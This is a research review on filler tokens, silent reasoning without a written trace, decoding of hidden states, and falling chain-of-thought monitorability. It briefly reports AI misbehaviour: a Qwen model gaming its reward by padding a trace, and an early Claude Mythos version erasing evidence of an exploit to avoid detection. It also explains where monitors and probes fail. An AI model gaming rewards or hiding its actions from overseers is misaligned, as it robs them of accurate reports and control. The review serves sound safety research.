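The gains for the Claude Opus models and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far too large to be noise. Performance improved most on arithmetic, contrary to what Pfau and colleagues had expected. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, which went from 19.2% to 21.9% when the prompt contained the problem five times. Greenblatt has no filler results for that model, so the early date applies only to gains from repetition.

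More filler helped only up to a point. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 56.5% with counting to 30, 58.7% with counting to 100 and 55.5% with counting to 1,000. Filler also helped much less than written reasoning, with which Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. The gain from filler on those problems was about an eighth as large.

### Wording and type of filler

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the prompt might just make the model expect to answer correctly. The prompt did say the filler was there "to give you extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt responded by varying this explanation in tests of Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. The last two rows of the table come from an earlier comparison of other types of filler in the original post.

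| What followed the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% |
| Counting to 300, with the usual explanation | 51.1% |
| Counting to 300, no explanation | 50.4% |
| Counting to 300, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The usual explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |
| Repeated ellipses | 50% |
| 300 words of lorem ipsum | 51% |

The filler tokens themselves clearly matter, but the description of them hardly does. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tests 17 types of filler, including digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers and lists of animals. Almost all of them helped Opus 4.5, and none hurt it. Other models are more sensitive to the type of filler. With Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, the types that did the most harm when the prompt had no solved examples helped the most when it had ten. Some word lists reduced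 the accuracy of the larger Qwen3.5-397B from about 90% to nearly zero, mainly because it abandoned the required format and wrote long replies. In such cases the filler changes how the model behaves as well as what it can compute.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested 13 models with counting to 100. Opus 4.5 gained 10.0 points on multiplication and 11.2 on arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but declined slightly on arithmetic. The largest gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. The researchers wrote the start of the reply for most models but couldn't do so for Opus 4.6, so the answers they could score may not be typical.

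### Questions that chain two or three facts

Results on maths problems don't show whether filler helps with anything besides calculation. Greenblatt next tested multi-hop questions, where one fact leads to another. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops, from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon. A three-hop question asks for the motto of the state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium.

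Earlier evidence on such questions was mixed. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so that the models couldn't have memorized the combined answer. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used real facts in unlikely combinations and designed the questions so that guessing the most common answer would score under 5%.

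| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, counting to 300 | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the start of its answer, limited the reply to 20 tokens and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning may still have occurred, and Greenblatt put the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%.

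We would expect the sharp drop with each hop if filler adds width but no depth. A newer model with a different design handled more hops without filler. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped transformer, with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handmade prompts. One family of prompts identified an inventor through a capital city's airport and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname.

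| How the prompt identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops and Sol's at two or three, and suspects that looping explains the difference. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes it to Astra being a more intelligent model. The test can't establish which explanation is right, because the two models may differ in many other ways and the prompts shown were the ones Subramani found most instructive.

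### What the extra tokens might be doing

If filler adds no depth, it must help with two-hop questions in some other way, even though the second fact depends on the first. Width can sometimes substitute for depth. While some columns work out Tesla's age, others could look up elements 85, 86 and 87, and the answer position would only have to choose among them. Nobody has shown that models do this. A reader on Redwood Research's blog proposed that models might instead make many unreliable attempts in parallel and take something like a majority vote. A vote should help mainly on questions where the right answer is already more common than any single wrong one. Researchers could check this by sampling many answers to each question without filler, then testing whether filler mainly improves accuracy on those questions.

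Greenblatt also compared chains of facts with sums of independent facts, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death plus the number of crusades. Models were better at adding N facts than at following N hops, and filler helped substantially with the sums. These results support the parallel-work explanation, though Greenblatt had expected a larger difference.

Repeating a question may also help because the model can process every word of the second copy with the whole question in view. A commenter on Greenblatt's first post gave the example of a bag of red and blue marbles in which the chance of drawing two reds is 1/5, and so is the chance of drawing two blues. The model can't infer that there are equal numbers of each colour until it reaches the second "1/5", and by then it has already processed the first half of the problem without that fact. Pfau and colleagues created this situation on purpose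 in 2SUM-Transform. On the competition problems, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B gained more from repetition than from counting, which the benefit of rereading would explain. Opus 4.5 gained equally from both, so either it can reread the question from the filler positions or its gain doesn't come from rereading. If rereading matters, moving the decisive fact to the start of the question should shrink the gain from repetition.

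Filler now seems unlikely to help only with arithmetic, although Greenblatt's maths results were also consistent with that, since even the word problems involve some. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 questions without numbers, such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, and filler raised its accuracy from 61% to 70%. Greenblatt suggested testing whether filler helps a model judge if a piece of code is correct or malicious, which would give more evidence about tasks that matter for safety.

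The most contested interpretation was Greenblatt's claim that the results show "(very basic) meta-cognition", meaning that a model decides, somewhat flexibly, what to work on at each filler token. Commenters replied that extra parallel operations need no such decision. For example, the small model that solved 3SUM needs only a fixed rule that assigns pairs to dots by position. Greenblatt conceded that another word would have been better. Telling Opus 4.5 what the filler was for made almost no difference, so the wording controls don't support the stronger claim either. It would be better evidence if a model were given two questions, told which one to work on during the filler, and improved only on that one.

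All these accounts assume that the filler positions process the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-235B by blocking attention from the filler to everything before it. On multiplication without solved examples, the filler still improved accuracy, even though it can't have processed the question in that setting. The researchers suggest that it may have changed how the model spreads its attention or counts positions. Their tests with other tasks and fillers didn't point to a single mechanism. However, the cache transplants by Brauer and colleagues moved the model towards another question's answer, so in that experiment the filler positions held information specific to the question. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't establish hidden reasoning without the blocking test, which outside researchers can't run on Claude or Gemini.

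### Filler that the model writes

In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the filler, but a model can also write its own. *Preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* reports that Claude models got modestly better at arithmetic when they first had to write "the quick brown fox" many times. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, with its reasoning switched off, to write 25 numbers before solving a system of equations. When it complied, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 45.8%.

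For monitoring, it matters more whether a model can use such text for a task that the text doesn't mention. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. Counting to 100 raised the share of odd products it caught from 33.5% to 44.5%, and it multiplied as accurately as before. But the extra task was very easy, because a product is odd only if both numbers are odd, which the model could tell from their last digits. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder conditions.

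They also tried to train the ability into Qwen3-235B, with little success. Reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences for certain fillers, such as colours and fruits, but no lasting advantage from using them. In another experiment, the model reasoned about two school maths questions in turn, and was rewarded in ways meant to make it work on the second question while writing about the first. Instead, it exploited flaws in the scoring. For example, when the reward favoured a second reasoning trace that was short relative to the first, the model padded the first. Removing the padded trace didn't lower accuracy on the second question, so the model hadn't done any useful work for that question there.

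## What happens inside the model at filler positions, and whether it can be read

Accuracy tests can show that filler helps a model, but researchers have to look at the model's hidden states to find out what it computes at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues did this with two large open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). In one of their examples, the model has to add two atomic numbers, 77 (iridium) and 35 (bromine), and give the sum immediately. It fails without filler but answers 112 with it, and the researchers could recover 77, 35 and 112 from the hidden states at the filler positions.

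### Four tasks with a hidden step

In every task, the model needs some intermediate value that it never writes down.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% | 72% | – | – |
| Two facts | Iridium's atomic number plus bromine's | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
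| System of equations | 3da − 79, given ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21 and so on | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

The equations require no recalled facts, since every value follows from numbers in the prompt, and there filler nearly doubled DeepSeek's accuracy. (Kimi had an easier version.)

DeepSeek's small gain on two-fact sums is the net result of larger changes in both directions. Filler turned about 9% of all its answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned roughly 6% from right to wrong. The benefit isn't universal among large models, either. A Qwen model with 480 billion parameters gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

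### From the question to the dots to the answer

The answer position gives 70 to 90% of its attention to the instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt. In DeepSeek without filler, the share of attention going to the question peaks at 15.8% in layer 40. With 100 filler dots, that share falls to 3 or 4%, and the dots receive 18%. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots. Much of the information therefore seems to travel from the question to the dots and then to the answer.

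Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and position and checked how often the top-ranked number was one of the values in the sum. The first number was easiest to read in the first few dots, and the second a little later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In the example, the order would be 77, 35, 112.

When the models got a two-fact sum wrong, the two numbers were still readable but the sum usually was not. With ten dots, the sum was among the two highest-scoring numbers for 22% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 2% of its wrong ones. Most of these errors therefore seem to come from addition rather than recall. On questions about capital cities, however, the city was harder to read when the answer was wrong, so the model had sometimes failed to retrieve it.

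Each answer to the equations depends on a chain of four earlier values, which allows a comparison with written reasoning. Without filler, DeepSeek works through the chain at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. With a written trace, each value appears just before the model writes it. We would expect this if dots add width but no serial depth, though the comparison is visual and covers a single task.

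### Why the answer rarely switches

A lens shows only that a value can be decoded. To test whether the model uses it, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the KV cache for the filler dots between matched questions. Suppose the donor question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of iridium and bromine (77 + 35 = 112), and the target question asks for the sum for gold and bromine (79 + 35 = 114). If the cache for the dots holds the first element's atomic number and the model uses it, copying the donor's cache into the target's run should push the answer from 114 towards 112.

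Across 405 pairs of this kind, the transplant moved the donor's answer from about 88th to 18th place in DeepSeek's ranking of next tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens had most often found the first number produced 93% of that rise. Copying the other 41 positions had a small effect and never produced the donor's answer. These results are good evidence that the model uses what the lens finds at those 12 positions.

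But the model gave the donor's answer in only 7.4% of these cases. The gap was similar in the one-fact transplant described earlier, where the donor's answer reached 11th place but became the output only 13% of the time. At 11th place, ten tokens still rank higher. The transplant also leaves the target's question in place, where the answer position can read it directly, so the model has evidence for both 112 and 114. If the two compete, the model should give the donor's answer more often when it was already getting the target question wrong. It did so in 22% of the one-fact cases where it had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly.

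Some transplants disrupt the calculation. On the equations, transplants changed 35% of answers, but only 6% of all answers became the donor's. Disruption alone wouldn't lift one specific number by more than 200 places, as happened on the equations, so the dots do carry the value. Because the dots influence the answer without determining it, a monitor that read 77 from them would identify a number the model was using, but couldn't reliably predict the answer from the dots alone.

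### Decoding without knowing the answer

To look for 77 in the dots, the researchers had to know that 77 was the right number. An auditor usually wouldn't know this, so Brauer and colleagues built a pipeline that needs no labels and no training:

1. Save the hidden state at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the upper half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average over many questions of the same type, which generally helps to remove tokens that score highly on every question, such as formatting.
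3. Add up the results over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give this list to a judge, which is another language model, and ask what numbers or concepts the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

In symbols, the total for a token v is

score(v) = Σ over layers l and positions s of [ p(v | l, s) − average p(v | l, s) ]

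One list in the paper starts with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5" and "uranium" further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93, so a judge who knows some chemistry can pick out the two numbers.

The next table shows how often the pipeline recovered the hidden value when the model answered correctly. A value counted as recovered if it was among the top two tokens on the list or among the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact sums, both numbers had to appear.

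| Task and model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

The judge helps most on DeepSeek's two-fact sums. To find out why, the researchers altered the lists. The judge's accuracy fell to about 1% when they gave it the list from a different question, so it wasn't guessing from the type of task. When they removed everything except numbers, Sonnet's accuracy on DeepSeek's sums fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as with no judge. Sonnet's accuracy fell to 39% when they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones.

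In the last test, the list no longer contained the correct numbers, yet Sonnet still named both of them 39% of the time. It presumably saw the names of the elements and supplied the atomic numbers itself, so Brauer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the judge selects numbers from the list and doesn't generate them. The element names are also in the question. Anyone who reads "iridium plus bromine" can work out 77, 35 and 112 without access to the model, and the study doesn't compare its pipeline with a reader who has the prompt. The equations are better evidence about the pipeline, because their random numbers and nonsense variable names give a judge nothing to infer from, and recovery was still 82% without a judge.

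### What the pipeline leaves out

All these tasks have an intermediate value with a short name, and nobody had trained the models to hide it. The researchers limit their claims to such conditions and didn't test whether the pipeline can recover a plan or an intention to deceive. A capable judge might infer one from related words on the list. But some computations may never bring a relevant word near the top of the list, and a model could learn to make its hidden states look harmless.

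A different lens might not help, since a Jacobian lens found 77-type values in DeepSeek at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, with accuracy within two points. Both lenses translate hidden states into vocabulary entries, so they miss anything the model stores in another form. The pipeline also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to audit Claude, Gemini or GPT. Subtracting the average requires many questions of the same type, which an auditor looking at one strange transcript may not have. Without that step, Sonnet's accuracy on one set of two-fact sums fell from 82% to 74%.

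### Words that a model is disposed to say

Researchers at Anthropic can read the hidden states of the company's own models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used their Jacobian lens on several versions of Claude. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" to complete, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively higher layers at the last token.

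They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven". The sentence had nothing to do with arithmetic, so Sonnet was using ordinary words as filler, much as DeepSeek used dots. Over many such trials, the target appeared in the lens a substantial fraction of the time, more often in larger models, and almost never without the instruction.

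Swapping one concept for another often changed the model's answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those for the filler transplants, probably because Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every position, including in the question, so no copy of the original concept remained to influence the answer, at least in the form that the lens reads.

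The directions that the lens reads account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states, but they have most of the effect on this kind of reasoning. The model can do other tasks without them. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in these directions made the model name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The model also broke lines at about the right width, which requires keeping track of their length, while the lens showed no numbers. A lens can therefore miss information that a model is using, especially in routine tasks.

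Some of the words the lens found are directly relevant to safety. "Leverage" and "manipulation" appeared during alignment tests where the model's output didn't always express such thoughts, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model trained to write malicious code. This is closer to reading an intention than anything in the filler experiments. But a single word such as "manipulation" doesn't show whether the model plans to manipulate someone or has noticed someone else trying to.

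### Descriptions in full sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns a hidden state into sentences, which can say more than a list of words. It trains two language models together. A verbalizer receives a hidden state h and writes a description, and a reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce h. Training reduces the squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ. The usual score, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, is the fraction of variance explained:

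FVE = 1 − Σ ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ ‖h − average h‖²

It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average state.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained one version that scored about 0.8 on Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description scored 0.64. The verbalizer can therefore get much of its score by repeating text that an auditor already has.

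The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about a Korean language program that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the verbalizer mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training. When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Penalizing them only briefly at the end worked better.

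Despite these problems, auditors have found the method useful. Bazzani and Mossing report that it revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the evidence of an exploit it had written, and the method described this as an attempt to avoid detection. These cases involve something like intentions, though a reader who saw the cleanup might have drawn the same conclusion without the method.

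Their own tests on Qwen3-8B gave mixed results:

- **Hidden knowledge.** Qwen was better at identifying an author's age group, historical period or native language from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a strong reader may have less need of the descriptions.
- **Made-up results.** When a broken tool made a task impossible and Qwen invented a result, some descriptions used phrases such as "mock license records". False alarms were rare, at about 1%, but the detection rate varied a great deal between training runs.
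- **Hints.** The descriptions had to reveal whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design improved performance after the early stages. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which such tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

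The best position to read depended on what was being looked for. In models trained to keep a secret word, the word was easiest to find at the start of the reply. Signs of an invented result were about equally common throughout the invented passage. The choice of position matters because describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Averaging the hidden states over a stretch of text reduces the compute needed. This helped reveal invented results but made the secret word harder to find.

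### Models that reason in vectors

Latent reasoning models feed the final hidden state at one position back in as the input at the next, without choosing a word. Each of these steps adds serial depth, which a fixed row of dots does not. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, both built on the smallest GPT-2 and given six latent steps per question. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps, so there was little in those steps to explain. On school maths problems, the models typically needed about half to two thirds of the steps.

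For the maths problems, the researchers searched for the expected solution by working backward from the answer. In one question, 3 crosswords take 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus take 5 minutes each, for a total of 70 minutes. Starting from 70, the researchers looked for the subtotals, 30 and 40, among the top ten tokens at earlier latent positions. They then looked for the numbers that produce 30 and 40, either at still earlier positions or in the question.

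This search found a complete solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers and 71% of CODI's, but only 36% and 24% of their incorrect ones. Solutions borrowed from other problems matched at most 8% of the time, but that control is rather easy to pass because other problems use different numbers. A wrong solution built from the same numbers would be a stricter test. The search also relied on the numbers in the question. Without them, CODI's rate fell from 71% to 8%, because the lens mostly found its intermediate results rather than the numbers it started from.

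Dilgren and Wiegreffe infer that the models follow ordinary solution steps when they succeed. This is plausible, since both designs learn from models that write their steps out. The result is weaker evidence about a large model that develops its own methods. The search works only if the auditor already knows the solution, and it succeeded less often on longer problems. For Coconut, the success rate fell from 99% at two steps to 38% at five.

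### Hidden-state readers against text readers

Reading hidden states is worthwhile only if it reveals something that a good reader of the text would miss. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a benchmark of nine tasks to test whether it does, mostly on traces from Qwen3-32B. They compared three kinds of probe with GPT-5.2 monitoring the trace and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

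For seven of the tasks, the score is the share of positive cases that a method flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a method that flags every case scores 0. The researchers also tested each method on data unlike its training data.

| What the method has to predict | Familiar kind of data | New kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reasoning will end within 100 tokens | Probes far ahead | Probes far ahead, monitors below chance |
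| Whether the model agreed only to please the user | Monitor 0.83, linear probe 0.81 | Word frequencies hold up best, the rest near chance |
| Whether a professor's hint determined the answer | Monitor 0.77, linear probe 0.66 | Attention probe 0.67, monitor without examples 0.46 |
| Whether the answer is unusual for this model | Monitor ahead of probes, all weak | Most methods near chance |
| Whether the trace is unusually long for its question | Monitor ahead, attention probe close | Monitor ahead, attention probe close |
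| How confident the model will say it is afterwards | Probes and word frequencies ahead, none above 0.48 | Monitor ahead, all near chance |

Probes have their clearest advantage in predicting when the reasoning will end. Each label there required at least 45 of 50 continuations to agree, a strict standard for a settled outcome. GPT-5.2 predicted that nearly every trace would end soon, whereas the probes ranked the cases well, with AUCs above 0.90 on new data. Probes were also better at predicting whether a frustrated Gemma model would use a command to delete itself, but much of that advantage came from better-chosen thresholds. The monitors that gave a confidence score had AUCs about as high as the probes did.

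Reading the text works better than probing when detection requires a sense of what is normal. A language model can estimate how long a typical solution to a problem would be, while most probes have no such baseline. On familiar data, the text monitor was also best at detecting the professor's influence, but it lost that advantage on physical reasoning questions.

Ivanova and colleagues report that methods other than language-model monitors did best on six of the nine tasks. That count includes the word-frequency classifier, which never sees a hidden state, so the count doesn't measure how often hidden states beat text. The trained classifiers also learned from many labelled examples, sometimes tens of thousands, while GPT-5.2 saw a handful at most. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which text monitors fall short. They say most of these tasks don't resemble real deployment, largely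 because text monitors already do well on the realistic ones.

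## How much a model can work out without writing anything

A computation has to appear in the trace only if the model can't do it silently. To find out how much a model can do silently, researchers make it answer immediately and look for the hardest problems it can still solve. They usually measure a problem's difficulty by how long a person takes to solve it. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the time people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time when it must answer without writing a trace.

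### How researchers fit a time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed time horizons for ordinary tasks, on which models can reason and use tools freely. The no-CoT version keeps the method and takes away the reasoning. Researchers give each problem a human time t, record whether the model solved it, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here p(t) is the chance of success, h is the horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. The odds of success are (h/t)ˢ, so the chance is one half when t equals h.

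Suppose a model gives these results:

| Human time | Solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds fall by a factor of four whenever the human time quadruples, so s is 1, and the horizon is four minutes. Another model with the same horizon and s = 0.5 would solve only 67% of the one-minute problems but 33% of the 16-minute ones, so two models with equal horizons can differ a lot in how reliably they solve short problems.

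On multiple-choice questions, researchers first correct for guessing. If c is the chance of guessing right, they replace the accuracy a with (a − c)/(1 − c). With four options, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%.

The human times are often estimates. Even for its ordinary tasks, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. If every estimate is double the true time, the horizon also doubles, but the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. Errors that grow with the length of the problem are more serious, because they also distort the trend. METR found that its own trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

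Memorized answers can also inflate a horizon. If a hard problem and its solution were in the training data, a model can repeat the answer without working it out, and the fit would count this as silent reasoning. Newly generated problems avoid this, but many standard benchmarks have been public for years.

The method also can't estimate the horizon reliably when a model solves nearly every problem. If the model in the example had solved every problem up to 16 minutes, the curve would have no visible drop, and a horizon of 30 minutes would fit the results about as well as one of 30 hours.

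### From three minutes to perhaps half an hour

Greenblatt's results on competition problems show the trend without relying on how long people take to solve them. With no written reasoning and no filler tokens, models' scores ranged from 16.6% for GPT-4 to 45.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The *Think Fast* suite (2026) covers many more kinds of task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, uses 37 of its benchmarks. The model gives a short answer in 31 of them and writes something longer, such as a program, in the other 6. Longer answers give the model some written tokens to compute with, so the short ones are a better test of what it can work out without writing.

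GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes on this suite, though the 95% interval ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The team's median forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, the team estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. If that is right, Astra passed 7 minutes more than a year earlier than forecast and may already have reached 30 minutes.

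Researchers told Astra to give its final answer as the first token, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 reached that score on 4. The researchers could barely fit a curve to Astra's results, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

| Problems included in the fit | Horizon (median of resampled fits) | 95% interval |
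|---|---|---|
| 31 short-answer benchmarks | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the suite |
| The same, plus 10 imaginary ones | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| All 37 benchmarks, plus 10 imaginary ones | 32 minutes | 13 minutes to 1.3 hours |
| Competition maths only | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |

A commenter asked what justified assuming total failure, since that assumption changed the estimate so much. The team replied that the curve isn't informative without the assumption either, and that Astra would presumably fail longer puzzles because it does badly on some that take people only minutes. The team also varied the number of imaginary benchmarks from 1 to 20 and their minimum length from 1 to 32 hours. The median horizon stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

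The reply is reasonable, but it means the upper end of the estimate comes mostly from the assumption. The curve also fits that assumption poorly. With the fitted values (h = 18.7 minutes and s = 0.554), the formula predicts that Astra would solve about 26% of two-hour problems, although the fit assumed it would solve none. The slope is so shallow that the 80% horizon is only 1.5 minutes, which means Astra would fail one in five problems that take a person that long.

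The estimate for competition maths is more convincing because it doesn't rely on imaginary problems. A simpler way to see the improvement is to compare the two models on the same 37 benchmarks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. Some of this difference may come from Astra's different system prompt, which helped to suppress its reasoning, but a prompt is unlikely to explain gains of 40 or 50 points on individual benchmarks.

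AISI measured the same ability separately, using only maths problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before solved only problems estimated to take such a student 6 minutes or less.

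*Think Fast*, written in September, gives AISI's estimate for Astra as 30 minutes. This lower figure may come from the earlier AISI evaluation of monitorability included in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. The difference matters little, because both figures are at least five times the previous maximum and within the range *Think Fast* found for competition maths. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

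### Better prediction and silent reasoning

One likely cause is that base models have become better at predicting text. A base model is a model after its first training on next-token prediction and before any later training. The standard measure of its accuracy is perplexity. If the model gives the N tokens of a new text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens of a text, its perplexity on that text is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the logarithm of perplexity is the average training loss.

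OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect no-CoT capability (how well a model reasons without a written trace) and controllability (how well it can control what it writes in its trace). The researchers found that lower perplexity and some architecture changes improve no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. They call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

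The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, reporting a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a reasoning trace. It calls on all leading developers to publish both figures, as OpenAI has done.

Ordinary text often gives a result without the working, as when an article lists items and then states their total. To predict the total, a model has to add up the items in one forward pass, and its training loss is lower if it succeeds. Many of the easy gains in prediction come from grammar and common facts. Once a model has learned those, more of the remaining loss is probably in tokens that require calculation or inference, so further progress should depend more on reasoning that the model does without writing it out.

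A correlation across models can't establish that perplexity itself is the cause, because newer models also differ in size, training data and later training. OpenAI's perplexity record, which its chief scientist published in November (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), offers a rough check. Perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a large improvement began with GPT-5.3 (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

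The no-CoT scores partly match this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, accuracy rose by about 10 points on Greenblatt's competition problems and about 15 on arithmetic. Perplexity had barely changed, so something else must have produced those gains, perhaps later training on mathematics. Accuracy then rose much more. On a set of competition problems in the *Think Fast* suite, apparently taken from Greenblatt's, GPT-5.5 scored 39% and Astra 77%.

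GPT-4.5 would make a useful test because, as Mowshowitz notes, its perplexity was similar to GPT-5.5's, although it was larger and came out much earlier. If perplexity determines how well a model does without a reasoning trace, GPT-4.5 should do about as well as GPT-5.5. If it does much worse, the later training explains more of GPT-5.5's performance.

The perplexity record also has weaknesses. Scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The company acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

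### Looped models

Better prediction lets a model make more use of the layers it has. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, gets more layers to work with. The software runs the text through the same L layers R times before it picks the next token. The weights don't change between passes, but each pass starts from the hidden states that the last one produced, so the serial depth at every position is

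R × L

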